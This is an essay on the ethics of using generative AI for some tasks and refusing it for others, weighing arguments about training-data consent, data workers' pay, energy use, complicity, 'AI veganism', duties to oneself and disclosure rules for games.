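# Using AI for some things and refusing it for others: the ethics of consistency, complicity and boycott

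## What people refuse when they refuse AI

Selective refusal of AI means using AI for some activities and refusing, for moral reasons, to use it for others. Arguments about it mostly concern generative AI, programs that produce text, pictures or code on request. They belong to consumer ethics, the part of philosophy concerned with whether people may buy or use a product when someone behaved badly in making it.

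In *AI usage*, Heiss (2026) describes using AI for code but refusing it for images, video and prose. Heiss teaches, does research and writes a good deal of code, with help from Claude, a chatbot from the company Anthropic, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. A typical request is to translate a regression from one programming language into another, and Heiss generally rewrites the result. Heiss dismisses AI images and video with "Ew no", and explains at more length the refusal to use AI for prose, which is that writing is how Heiss thinks people think. Heiss also objects to polluting data centres, badly paid workers and disregard for intellectual property, and these objections apply to the coding tools as much as to any other use of AI. Heiss admits that using the tools anyway is hypocritical and feels bad about it.

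The only reason Heiss gives for treating the pictures differently from the code is taste, since Heiss finds their style repulsive. That is a good reason not to make them, but it isn't a moral one. An illustrator who avoids image generators because they take work from other illustrators does have a moral reason. A moral justification for treating the two differently would require something wrong with the pictures that isn't wrong with the code, or something good about the code that makes up for a wrong they share.

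A domain is a kind of activity in which somebody might use AI, such as illustration, programming, teaching or medicine. Selective refusal means declining generative AI in some domains while using it in others. General refusal means declining it in every domain, as far as possible. Some use is hard to avoid, since search engines now include generated answers in their results whether the user wants them or not.

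### Upstream and downstream harm

Upstream harm is harm that people do in making and running AI systems, whatever a given user does with them. Downstream harm comes from a particular use, so it varies from one domain to another. If a company copied a novel to train a chatbot, it did so before the user made any request, and the wrong is the same whether the user wants a poem or a spreadsheet formula. When a student has the chatbot write an essay and learns nothing, the harm comes from that use. Electricity is a little harder to classify because each request uses some. It counts as upstream here because the damage from a power station doesn't depend on what the answer is for.

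Writers and artists object above all that companies trained their systems on work taken without consent. In July 2026 a US federal judge approved a settlement in which Anthropic, after using pirated books to train Claude, will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). An earlier ruling in the same case found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites.

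In September 2026 an appeals court ruled the other way on a different sort of system. It rejected Ross Intelligence's defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Ross had trained a legal search engine on summaries belonging to its competitor Thomson Reuters. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes this as the first such ruling by a US appeals court, and adds that the case did not involve generative AI. Authors are divided over the decision, which Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls a disservice to fair use. The writers suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were still waiting for a ruling on fair use in late November, when Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) announced that the final briefs had been filed.

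Courts can't settle the moral question, though. An illustrator who objects that nobody asked permission can still object if the copying turns out to be lawful. Bowman (2026), an academic, separates law from ethics in the opposite direction in *Against Vibes Part 2*, a post on whether one ought to use these models at all. Bowman doubts that training harms anyone, even if it infringes copyright, and thinks copyright in its present form does significant harm.

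Another objection to AI concerns data labour, the human work of labelling pictures, checking a chatbot's answers and filtering out disturbing material. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. The most common pay band was $200 to $300 a month, against a national average of $540, and 60 of the 134 reported seeing graphic content every day. The respondents were volunteers from a messaging channel run by a workers' collective, so they may not be typical. In the United States, the Communications Workers of America (CWA) union surveyed 160 data workers. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and a quarter relied on public assistance.

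By contrast, Scale AI, a company that supplies this kind of work, told AFP (2025) that it pays at least the minimum wage wherever it operates. Both accounts can be true. In a smaller Kenyan survey, with 57 responses, WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Only two men in ten, and none of the women, earned enough to cover their living and working costs by WageIndicator's estimate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to judge pay against the minimum wage or against those costs. Lower demand can also hurt these workers. More than 1,000 of them lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with a Nairobi firm and withdrew from the country.

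The environmental objection draws on large figures for electricity use. Data centres worldwide used 447 terawatt-hours (447 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025 and are forecast to use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026 (IANS, *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026*, 2026). In November the International Energy Agency warned that demand could double by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). AI accounts for only part of these totals, which also include data centres that stream films and hold bank records, but Wilson and colleagues describe it as the main driver of the growth.

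It is less clear what the totals mean morally. Bowman points out that electricity use causes harm only through emissions, which depend on how the power is generated. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, a critique of the case for university bans, the philosopher De Fine Licht (2025) argues that AI consumes little compared with industry, transport and housing. De Fine Licht also gives an estimate of 700,000 litres of water for training GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Water totals are harder to judge because a litre drawn for cooling matters far more in a dry region than in a wet one.

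The remaining upstream objection is that AI companies are gaining too much power. Wilson and colleagues report a projection of $580 billion for worldwide investment in data centres in 2025, more than the $540 billion going into oil supply, and they expect over half of the next five years' spending to be in the United States. This spending does not by itself give the companies power over people. Bowman, who accepts this objection but none of the other standard ones, argues that machines can now sometimes do work that once needed skilled people, if imperfectly, and that this moves bargaining power from labour to the capital that owns the machines. Enthusiasts answer that AI gives ordinary people skills they never had. Bowman replies that this might be true if the models were small enough to run on devices that everybody owns, but that the industry owns the only useful ones. Bowman made this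 judgement in March 2026, and it weakens as the models that people can run at home improve.

Downstream objections concern the effects of using the tools. A magazine that generates its cover does not commission an illustrator. A reader may mistake a generated essay for a person's considered view. Heiss finds the tools most damaging to learners, who don't yet know enough to notice a wrong answer and never build the skill the exercise was meant to teach. Some errors are also dangerous. A wrong dose in a medical note can injure a patient, whereas a misplaced bracket in a charting script usually just stops the script.

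How much of this harm occurs depends on the details of the use, even within one domain. Moses (2026), a programmer who uses AI for code as Heiss does, illustrates a blog with generated pictures. The blog earns nothing, and Moses would not have paid an artist, so without the generator it would have no pictures. If that is right, no illustrator lost a commission. The argument would not apply to a newspaper with an art budget. Bowman argues that when somebody submits a thoughtless machine-written research paper, the person, not the model, is to blame for wasting the reviewers' time. Users can therefore avoid much of the downstream harm by taking care, but careful prompting will not raise data workers' wages.

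Some complaints combine an objection to how AI is built with an objection to how it is used. Copyright owners say both that companies took their work and that the resulting systems now compete with them for paid work. An illustrator who refuses to use image generators may well have both objections in mind, but they support different refusals. The objection to taking the work applies to any system built that way, including a coding assistant, while the objection to competition applies to generating pictures that somebody would otherwise have paid for.

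### What a user gives a company

Companies do most of the upstream harm, so a user who worries about it needs to know what using AI contributes to those companies. It may contribute money, usage that impresses investors, data, and an example to other people.

Bowman thinks customers' money matters little, because it is a small amount compared with what investors and lenders put in, and most subscriptions appear to cost the companies more than they earn. Bowman concludes that neither using a model nor subscribing to one adds to the industry's power. That seems too quick. Investors put money in now because they expect customers later, and growth in users is part of their evidence, so even people who use a model for free may help a company raise money.

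Data means the prompts, corrections and files that people give a company, which may keep them and use them to improve its products. De Fine Licht describes the privacy concern that students may give away personal information without knowing where it will end up.

Some people refuse AI because of the example their use would set, which is the easiest reason to overlook. Jonathan Chan, in *Why I don't use generative AI* (2026), argues that even a perfectly ethical user of a perfectly ethical model could not guarantee the same of the people who follow. Chan does not want to start someone else on a path to sending $200 to a harmful corporation. Bowman argues more narrowly that uncritical use and uncritical reporting do the damage, because they lend credibility to the industry's claims. By that argument, a user who talks openly about a model's failures may be setting a good example.

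Different ways of getting at a model give these things in different amounts.

| Way of using AI | Money | Usage that impresses investors | Data | Example to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free account | None from the user | Yes | Often, depending on terms and settings | If others know of it |
| Flat subscription | The same sum each month, however heavy the use | Yes, and a paying customer too | Often, depending on terms and settings | If others know of it |
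| Pay-per-use access | Rises with every request | Yes | Depends on the contract | If others know of it |
| Model on one's own computer | None, if the model is free to download | A download at most | None, if it stays offline | If others know of it |

A heavy user on a flat subscription may cost the company more than the fee, while the company keeps nearly all of the fee from a subscriber who hardly logs in. With pay-per-use access, which programmers often use to connect their own software to a company's model, using less always lowers the bill. Running a model at home, with a program such as Ollama, gives the company almost nothing. Heiss mentions this option but has only played with it. Running the model at home doesn't change the fact that it was trained on other people's work and that people labelled the data.

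People can base their refusal on how they would be involved with AI, such as by paying for it or using it, rather than on the domain. Bowman, who has spent $10 on experiments, largely refuses to pay for generative models but does not think that merely using one is wrong.

### Reasons, and making a difference

These arguments often involve pro tanto reasons, a term from moral philosophy for reasons that count for or against an act but that other reasons can outweigh. The treatment of data workers might be a pro tanto reason against using a chatbot, but the good of translating a doctor's instructions for a patient who can't read them might outweigh it. De Fine Licht reconstructs the case for restricting AI at universities as an argument that a university has a strong pro tanto reason to restrict it. That leaves open what the university should do once it has weighed everything else. Much of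 the disagreement over selective refusal is about how much such reasons weigh. Two people can agree that data workers deserve better but disagree about how strongly that counts against a particular use.

The other term is difference-making. An act makes a difference to an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. Budolfson, in *Consumer Ethics, Food Ethics, and Beyond*, gives the example of a coffee shop whose managers force their staff to work on Thanksgiving for no extra pay. One argument is that buying breakfast there is wrong because it contributes to the mistreatment. The opposing argument, the inefficacy objection, is that the purchase's effects cannot make it wrong, because the staff will have to work whether or not you come, and one breakfast won't determine what the managers decide about next year.

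Budolfson's main lesson is that even if the staff are being wronged, it takes a separate argument to show that the customer does wrong. Some people base that argument on complicity, meaning responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrong. They think a customer can be complicit even if the customer's choice makes no difference. The same dispute arises when the customer is using a chatbot instead of buying breakfast.

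People give four main answers. General refusers hold that the upstream harms count against every use, and that even a careful user draws in others who will be less careful. Those who draw the line by domain hold that AI does much more harm in some activities than in others, so a person can rightly accept it in one and refuse it in another. Boycotters refuse to use particular companies' AI, whatever the domain, and want enough people to join them to make those companies change what they do. Others, including de Fine Licht, think it is better to use AI responsibly and address its harms by other means, such as guidelines, education, regulation or donations.

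## The case for refusing AI everywhere

People who refuse generative AI altogether tend to have many reasons. *The case against generative AI* (Lyman, 2026) lists more than 50, from stolen labour to the price of consumer electronics. But a long list doesn't by itself justify refusing AI everywhere. Someone who worries about misinformation can stop asking chatbots for facts and still use them to tidy up code. General refusers need an objection that applies to every use, and they base it on the upstream harms, which are those involved in producing the AI.

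1. People have done serious wrong in making and running today's generative AI.
2. The same few companies, and often the same models, supply AI in every domain.
3. So anyone who uses generative AI, in whatever domain, uses a product of that wrongdoing and gives something to the companies responsible.
4. That is a strong pro tanto reason not to use it, even if one person's use changes very little.
5. In no domain does AI do enough good to outweigh that reason.
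6. Therefore people ought to refuse generative AI in every domain, as far as they can.

If this is right, drawing a line between code and pictures, as Heiss does, does not reduce the wrong. There is some evidence for premise 2 in programming. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) asked scientists which AI tool they used most when they programmed. Of the 609 who answered, 472 named a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, and only 88 named a tool made for programmers. Most were getting their code from the same systems that other people use to write essays. Picture generators fit the premise less well because some come from separate companies. An illustrator who rejects Midjourney but programs with Claude is rejecting one firm and using another, though they may have the same objection to how both trained their models.

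Critics dispute different premises of the argument. Bowman denies most of premise 1 and accepts only that the industry is gaining power and harming people with it. De Fine Licht also thinks the environmental part of premise 1 is overstated. Boycotters think premise 2 hides morally important differences between companies. People who accept AI in some domains and refuse it in others deny premise 5.

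The inefficacy objection applies to premise 4, at least if the reason is supposed to lie in the effects of one person's use. General refusers can answer that a user may be complicit without changing anything. Cecile (2026), a programmer, raises a related doubt in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, accepting that AI risks terrible harm but arguing that nobody can boycott it out of existence. That counts against people who refuse AI in the hope of ending it, but not against those who only want no part in it, since they needn't expect it to stop.

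Bowman, who doubts that users give the industry any power, also denies premise 3, but Bowman's other views weaken this denial. In an addendum to the post, Bowman accepts that usage figures may support continued investment, and calls this "a pretty compelling argument". Bowman also believes that any harmful action is unethical, however small the harm, and refuses to weigh harms against benefits. Together, these views leave little room to defend using a company's model. Bowman does use some commercial models, free of charge through a university job, and considers this necessary for understanding them and educating others.

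### The bargain with authors

The objection about consent usually concerns novelists and illustrators. Balaam (2025), in *Why I Don't Use AI*, an article in the programming magazine *Overload*, extends it to programmers. Much code is free to use on certain conditions. The author may ask for credit, or may add a share-alike clause, which obliges anyone who builds on the code to release the result on the same terms. Balaam argues that AI models break this bargain when they reproduce such code, or something derived from it, without credit or the right licence. He thinks website owners also had a bargain, in which they let search engines index their pages in return for visitors, on whom many sites depend for advertising income.

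This matters for selective refusal because Heiss and Moses allow themselves to generate code. If Balaam is right, the programmers whose work went into coding assistants are victims too.

Bowman asks who is harmed if somebody trains a model that reproduces code under the GPL, a well-known share-alike licence. There may well be no financial harm, since the author was giving the code away, but Balaam's argument doesn't depend on lost income. If you lend a friend your flat on condition that nobody smokes in it, and the friend smokes, you have a complaint even if the smell has gone by the time you get home. However, Balaam doesn't estimate how often a model's output follows one person's work closely enough for a licence to apply. When an assistant writes an ordinary loop that thousands of people have written before, it's hard to say whose terms anyone has broken.

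Balaam adds some practical complaints, including a study's finding that AI tools made open-source developers 19% less productive. The study tested tools from early 2025, which have improved a great deal since, so general refusers are better off without this point. Their main argument would apply just as much to a tool that worked perfectly.

### How use encourages more use

Jonathan Chan's worry about setting an example came from being influenced by other people's examples. In *Why I don't use generative AI*, Chan describes being in the minority at an academic workplace where colleagues increasingly talk about how they use language models. Their views on the ethics vary, but they all make Chan wonder whether models that are useful to everyone else would be useful to Chan too. Chan calls this a "mass effect" and doesn't want to add to it.

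Chan also rejects the compromise of using AI carefully and saying so. Presenting generated work without disclosing it would deceive readers, who would look for an author's intentions where there are none, but disclosing it signals endorsement. Nobody can attach an essay on their personal ethics of AI to every disclosure, and Chan doubts that readers would follow the advice anyway.

Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, similarly criticize people who admit that AI is dangerous for others but say they themselves check every output. They argue that such people set a risky example by talking up their own use.

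The argument from example doesn't apply to private use. If you ask a chatbot why your boiler is making a noise and tell nobody, you haven't deceived or encouraged anyone. Chan gives a separate argument against private use. Advertisers keep paying for space because they can track who clicks, and Chan guesses that AI companies similarly judge demand for their models by tracking how much people use them. Even private use would then help persuade a company that people want its product.

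Chan's evidence for the mass effect is personal experience, and people surely differ in how much influence they have. A head of department who praises a chatbot in a meeting will probably sway more people than a student who mentions one over lunch. Refusal can also set an example. Queer artists in the study *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) declined to use generative AI partly to resist its becoming normal and partly out of solidarity with other artists. Some limited their use rather than giving it up completely.

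Chan would probably still refuse AI if the upstream harms disappeared. Even an open model trained on data that people had agreed to share wouldn't interest Chan, who reads code partly to work out what its author meant and thinks generated code has no such meaning. This reason is specific to programming, and someone who wants a letter translated may not share it.

### Why scientists say they don't use AI

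The survey by O'Brien and colleagues gives some idea of how common these reasons are outside essays. It covered 868 scientists who program and ran in July and August 2025. Nearly all worked at universities, 843 were in the United States, and graduate students were the largest group. The sample isn't random, because participants were recruited through mailing lists and online communities.

About a quarter of the scientists did not regularly use AI for programming, and 210 people explained why in their own words. Ethical concerns and a wish to build or keep one's own programming skills each appeared in 45 of those answers. The next most common reasons were having no need for the tools (42), finding that they saved no time (41) and finding them unreliable (40).

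The 45 ethical answers often raised more than one concern:

| Ethical concern | Times named |
|---|---|
| Environment | 25 |
| AI companies and their practices in general | 24 |
| Mistrust of AI systems | 13 |
| Worse code everywhere | 5 |
| Breach of professional ethics | 5 |
| Loss of programming skill across the field | 2 |

The two most common concerns are mostly upstream, which fits the general refusers' view of where the gravest objections lie. But the survey covered only programming, so we can't tell from it whether these scientists also avoid AI when they write or make pictures, which would make them general rather than selective refusers. One scientist who named the environment as a concern would still use the tools "if I am desperate".

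Ethical objections look more common among employees in general. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026), which draws on a survey of 23,717 people, reports that half of employed American adults used AI at work at least a few times a year by February 2026. In workplaces that make AI available, Gallup found that 43% of those who never use it said they were ethically opposed, about twice the share among the scientists who gave their reasons. The wording of the questions may account for some of the gap, since people agree to a reason they are offered more readily than they think of it unprompted.

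### The comparison with veganism

Newspapers now call people who refuse AI "AI vegans". According to Making Science Public's *AI veganism* (2026), the phrase appeared in an online discussion in 2022, and David Joyner, an expert on online education, popularised it in a July 2025 article. In that article, republished as Georgia Tech's *‘AI Veganism’*, Joyner questions the assumption that people who avoid a new technology will accept it once they are used to it. Vegans don't generally start eating meat because they have got used to the idea. Joyner also sees parallels between the two groups' motives. Vegans worry about animals, the environment and their own health, while AI refusers worry about the people whose work trained the models, the use of electricity and water, and losing the ability to think critically.

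The comparison helps the general refuser in one way that Joyner doesn't discuss. Somebody who gives up beef because of how farmers treat cattle has the same reason to give up leather, which has different uses but comes from the same animals. General refusers think of AI-generated code and pictures in much the same way.

The comparison with veganism fails in other respects. Many vegans think it wrong to use animals at all, so no improvement in farming would satisfy them. But an AI company could pay authors for permission, pay its data workers properly and run on clean power. If it did, a person who refuses AI only because of the upstream harms would have to reconsider.

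The comparison with restaurant chicken fits the environmental objection to AI better than the objection about consent. A restaurant needs more chickens to serve more of these meals, and a chatbot needs more electricity to answer more questions, but it doesn't need to copy another novel for each answer. Money from today's users may still help pay for the next round of copying.

In *Should Vegans Use AI?*, Tennberg argues as a vegan against generative AI. By Tennberg's figures, data centres use about 4.5 billion cubic metres of water a year and animal farming uses at least 1.3 trillion, nearly 300 times as much, but Tennberg thinks small savings still matter. Tennberg also sees possible benefits in AI that professionals use within their own fields of research, and so does not argue for refusing it everywhere.

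Making Science Public objects to the comparison on more political grounds. It likens "AI veganism" to the "low carbon diet", an earlier phrase that made climate change feel manageable but drew attention away from industry and government. It argues that Microsoft, Google and Meta are building data centres whether or not individuals choose to use ChatGPT. That is true of any one individual, but the companies would be unlikely to keep building if they expected no customers.

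### AI that people can't avoid

The difference between AI and meat that critics mention most is that AI is harder to avoid. Ethical Globe's *Should we pursue AI Veganism or harness AI for animal freedom?* points out that you can decide not to buy cheese or leather shoes, but that AI already runs in search engines, email filters, online payments and social media. Everyone who uses the internet uses AI, so hardly anyone can manage general refusal if that means never using AI.

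Bender and Muldowney answer that people should stop treating everything companies sell as "AI" as one thing. Their example is optical character recognition, which turns a scanned page into text. Journalists and researchers were using it long before chatbots existed, and they can go on using it without defending chatbots. The same goes for a traditional spam filter. This distinction deals with much of the objection, since general refusal concerns only generative AI. It works less well for search and translation, where companies increasingly use generative models inside services that people already relied on.

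Sorting technologies this way is also risky for general refusers. Their main argument is about how a system is made, so it would apply to an older system if badly paid workers had labelled its data, but not to a generative model built with consent and decent pay.

Another reply comes from veganism. Vegans try to avoid exploiting animals "as far as is possible and practicable", and Ethical Globe suggests the same standard for AI. A recent employment case shows how someone can refuse to use AI himself while tolerating uses he doesn't control. In September 2026 the University of Kentucky excused David Durman, a research administrator, from personally using AI because it conflicted with his humanist beliefs. *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Durman objects to generative AI but not to autocorrect. He may still have to attend meetings that involve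 AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through websites that run on it.

Unavoidable use is a weak objection to general refusal, then, because people can only be expected to refuse where they have a choice. But "practicable" can be interpreted broadly or narrowly. A programmer whose employer demands AI-generated code might refuse AI at home but use it at work, much as a selective refuser might. The programmer would stop using it at work as soon as the employer allowed, though, whereas someone who draws the line by domain thinks some uses are fine.

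Chan's argument about usage figures makes the standard stricter. If companies count every generated answer as a sign of demand, someone refusing AI has a reason to turn off AI answers in search or switch search engines, rather than just scroll past them.

### Who pays for a refusal

Refusers bear some of the burden themselves. The artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* didn't use a generator, yet they now feel they have to prove that their work is real. Burdens on other people are harder to justify. Nugent (2026), in *The right to not use AI at work*, suggests that Durman, who helps university researchers prepare grant applications, may be limiting his effectiveness by refusing to look at helpful information. If so, the researchers might lose by it. Nugent adds that another humanist could sincerely think it immoral not to use AI where it makes people more productive.

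American employment law generally requires an employer to accommodate a sincere religious or comparable ethical belief that conflicts with a job, unless doing so would impose substantial extra costs on that particular business. The University of Kentucky decided that Durman could do the essential parts of his job without AI. His case is a weak test of this requirement, though, because nobody had required him to use AI. The university also agreed to his request, so no court had to rule on it.

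In the more serious version of this objection, supporters of AI often say that it brings health advice or education to people who urgently need it and would otherwise go without. Bender and Muldowney accept that these needs are real but deny that a chatbot is therefore a good way to meet them. They want people to ask what need they are trying to fill, whether the tool works as advertised, and how else they might meet at least part of the need. These are fair questions to ask a company that promises to transform education.

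The case for refusing AI everywhere is harder to apply when somebody has a tool that works and no other help available that evening, and medicine offers the hardest cases. People who refuse AI everywhere could insist that no benefit to a patient justifies using a product of wrongs done to others, but that is much stronger than premise 4, which claims only a strong reason that others might outweigh. Or they could allow an exception and give up premise 5 as it stands. They would still keep much of their case, because a reason outweighed by a patient's need still counts against having a chatbot write a birthday poem.

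## The case for drawing the line by domain

A medical diagnosis and a birthday poem may come from the same company's models. People who draw the line by domain can accept nearly everything that people who refuse all AI say about how that company behaved. But they think AI sometimes does enough good to outweigh the company's misconduct, and that some uses cause further harm.

In a simple model, using AI is wrong when *u* + *d* is greater than *b*, where *u* is the upstream reason against using AI, *d* is the harm that a particular use does, and *b* is the good that someone loses by refusing. Even if *u* is the same in every domain, *d* and *b* vary, so one person can consistently refuse pictures and accept code. The upstream harms alone justify refusing everywhere only if *u* is greater than *b* in every domain. Nobody can measure these quantities, and moral reasons don't always add together.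 Still, selective refusers need to show that AI does more harm, or less good, in the domains where they refuse it.

They can appeal to harm to other workers, duties to oneself, what an audience is entitled to expect, and the cost of refusing.

### Harm to other workers

In August 2022, Jason Allen won a fine arts competition at the Colorado State Fair with a picture made largely with Midjourney. *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) opens with this prize and defends the artists who protested that image generators steal from them.

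Goetze first asks what sort of theft it could be. A thief who takes a painting off a wall deprives the owner of it, but these artists still have their pictures. Image generators occasionally reproduce a picture from their training data almost exactly, but they imitate styles much more often. Users of the generator Stable Diffusion found that adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist, to their prompts produced high-quality fantasy scenes, and Rutkowski reports less interest in his commissioned work. But young artists imitate their heroes too. Goetze concludes that the companies stole the artists' labour.

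The argument comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that people own themselves, and therefore own their labour and what they make by working on materials that are free for anyone to use. For an artist, these materials include stories, techniques and pictures in the public domain. A developer who takes artists' finished pictures to build a model is like a baker who makes a cake from a farmer's stolen grain, because both do some work but have no right to the materials.

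But artists also learn from one another's pictures without asking, so if the developers are thieves, the artists are too. Goetze answers that whether this is theft depends on what people expected when they shared their work. Artists who post pictures online know that other artists will learn from them, and generally welcome it. They had no such understanding with companies gathering billions of pictures to train a model, so the companies needed to ask. Goetze compares the companies to a social network that takes what people post to keep in touch with friends and uses it for advertising.

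Goetze also distinguishes human imitators from image generators by their effect on artists. A human works slowly and from a few pictures at a time, while a generator draws on its whole training set and works fast enough to take over artists' paid work. The gains go to large technology companies. Goetze considers this unjust by the standard of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. Royalties wouldn't fix this, because artists would still lose the chance to earn a living from their craft.

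The argument about consent doesn't justify refusing AI pictures while accepting AI code. Goetze says that if image generators are theft, so are ChatGPT and Copilot. The argument about competition, however, depends on how the AI is used. A scientist who has a chatbot write a plotting script would probably have written it alone otherwise, so no programmer loses a job. But a software company that hires fewer junior programmers because it has AI coding assistants is doing much the same thing as a magazine that stops commissioning covers. "Code" is therefore too broad a category for judging competition, just as "pictures" was in the case of Moses's blog.

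Generators can also damage the activity itself. According to *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, some fan fiction writers have hidden their stories from the public to keep them from AI companies, and others have written sexually explicit stories to spoil the training data. If many writers hide their work, beginners will have less to read and learn from. The custom of sharing that Goetze describes would then weaken even among people who never use AI.

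Programmers often give their code away under open-source licences, which let anyone copy, change and reuse it, even for profit. Most illustrators who posted pictures online gave no such permission. If the wrong lies in using people's work in ways they didn't agree to, programmers who publish under these licences seem to have less to complain about.

This argument has some merit, but it doesn't excuse very much. The permission usually has conditions, and Balaam complained that AI models break them. Some code on the internet has no licence, so its author keeps the usual rights. Someone who chose a licence fifteen years ago was probably thinking of other programmers. Goetze's comparison with social networks suggests that permission in the small print isn't enough when people had something quite different in mind.

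The larger problem is that many coding assistants were trained on more than code. Most of the scientists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues got their code from general chatbots, which were also trained on books and websites. A programmer who licenses code can't give permission on behalf of a novelist. Open-source licences would justify a line between code and pictures much better if the assistant had been trained only on code from programmers who allowed it, and if it gave them the credit they asked for.

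### Duties to oneself

Heiss won't use AI for prose because writing is how people think. Aylsworth and Castro (2024), in *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?*, partly agree, but they don't think this is enough to give students a moral reason to write their own papers. Plenty of difficult mental activities, such as counting every blade of grass in your garden, aren't worth doing, and nobody has a duty to do them.

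Aylsworth and Castro also find other familiar reasons inadequate. Using a chatbot is cheating only if the teacher forbids it, and some teachers don't. Losing an ability is bad only if the ability was worth having. London taxi drivers memorise 25,000 streets, but Uber drivers get around well with a phone. A better argument would have to identify something valuable for its own sake, show that it is valuable, and explain why writing papers is a good way to serve it. The last step is easy to neglect. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, the fact that eating your car would give you certain nutrients doesn't mean you should eat it.

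They propose what Immanuel Kant called humanity, the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends. They argue that nobody can reject its value without relying on it, because anyone who argues that it doesn't matter gives reasons, and so uses and endorses the ability to judge reasons. They also borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher James Griffin, who imagines handing every decision to a kindly despot who would make him much happier, and says he would rather keep making his own decisions.

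Kant thought that people must respect this capacity in themselves as well as in others. One objection is that a duty to yourself can't bind you, because you could always release yourself from it. Aylsworth and Castro mention Paul Schofield's reply that you would be wronging your future self, who isn't around yet to release you.

They then argue, in outline:

1. You have a duty to cultivate your humanity, because it is valuable for its own sake.
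2. If you have a duty to cultivate something, and you come across a good and unique opportunity to do so, you ought to take it unless you have a good reason not to.
3. Writing your own humanities papers is an opportunity of this kind.
4. So you ought to write your own humanities papers.

Premise 2 has so many conditions because the duty to improve oneself is what Kant called an imperfect duty. It leaves people some freedom over when and how to fulfil it, so nobody has to take every opportunity for self-improvement. But Aylsworth and Castro think this freedom has limits, and they use an example from David Velleman to show why. Suppose you keep fit by swimming two mornings a week. One morning you are awake, the pool is open and you have nothing better to do, but you don't feel like going. If that is reason enough to stay at home, you were never committed to swimming. They call this the "if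 not now, when" test.

In support of premise 3, they point out that university students have usually just become old enough to make their own decisions about work, money and family. Writing a paper on Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* lets students question their values and have an expert comment on their reasoning. A chatbot might write a paper good enough to pass, but the student would still not have worked out what to think.

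Premise 3 is the hardest to defend, because students write many papers and could skip one without losing a rare opportunity. Aylsworth and Castro can reply that a student could give the same excuse for every paper. Their argument also depends on the teacher, since they accept that it holds only for well-designed assignments that somebody will read and comment on. A student who has to write a formulaic summary that nobody will read may have no such duty.

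Aylsworth and Castro take more seriously the objection that AI can make people better at thinking. Chess players now train with computers and play more accurately than earlier generations did. Aylsworth and Castro answer that the best players mastered the game before they learned from computers this way. For students, they favour banning chatbots completely on some assignments, because a student who is allowed to use one to fix an awkward sentence can easily slip into using it for the argument.

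They have no objection to using a chatbot for a travel summary. If a university wants an account of your conference trip before it pays your expenses, you can upload the receipts, let ChatGPT write the summary, and then check it for mistakes yourself, because you haven't missed a chance to reflect on your values. This puts the line within writing, between papers that help students decide how to live and paperwork that doesn't. It doesn't obviously require Heiss, an experienced academic, to write every blog post unaided. It also doesn't give a learner a moral duty to program without help, since programming, like chess, is not central to choosing one's ends. There may still be good practical reasons to learn it properly.

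This argument would hold even if AI companies paid every author and ran on clean power. It also avoids the inefficacy objection, because the person who decides not to write the paper is the one who loses by not writing it.

In 2026 US college writing teachers passed a resolution on the right to refuse generative AI, and the reply was that adopting AI can be equally conscientious. The two positions are compatible, because a right to refuse protects teachers who decide against AI without implying that colleagues who adopt it do wrong. Aylsworth and Castro quote one such colleague, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who lets students use ChatGPT if they tell him honestly how they used it. By Aylsworth and Castro's own argument, teachers must also set assignments that are worth the effort, whether they refuse AI or adopt it.

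### What an audience is entitled to expect

A student who submits a generated picture in a digital painting class deceives the teacher, but wouldn't if the assignment were to write a good prompt and touch up the result by hand. Goetze uses this example to show that passing off a machine's work as your own is wrong because it is dishonest, whether or not it is also theft.

This gives selective refusers another way to separate art from code. Players see a game's pictures and hear its voices, and they may care that a person made them. They never see the code and mostly want it to work. The disclosure rules on Steam, a popular online shop for computer games, roughly follow this line. Its owner, Valve, requires publishers to disclose ready-made AI content in marketing or in anything that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone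 Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* infers that the rule doesn't cover coding assistants or other tools that developers use behind the scenes to save time.

The Indie Game Awards have a stricter rule. Games "developed using generative AI are strictly ineligible for nomination", as quoted by The A.V. Club, and ScreenHub's *The Indie Game Awards 2025* reported the rule when nominations opened. On 18 December 2025 the organisers gave Game of the Year and Debut Game to *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, and two days later they withdrew both prizes. Video Games Chronicle's *Clair Obscur* (2025) reports the organisers' statement that the studio had agreed, when it submitted the game, that it had used no generative AI, but confirmed on the day of the ceremony that it had used some. *Blue Prince* became Game of the Year, and *Sorry We're Closed* took the debut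 prize.

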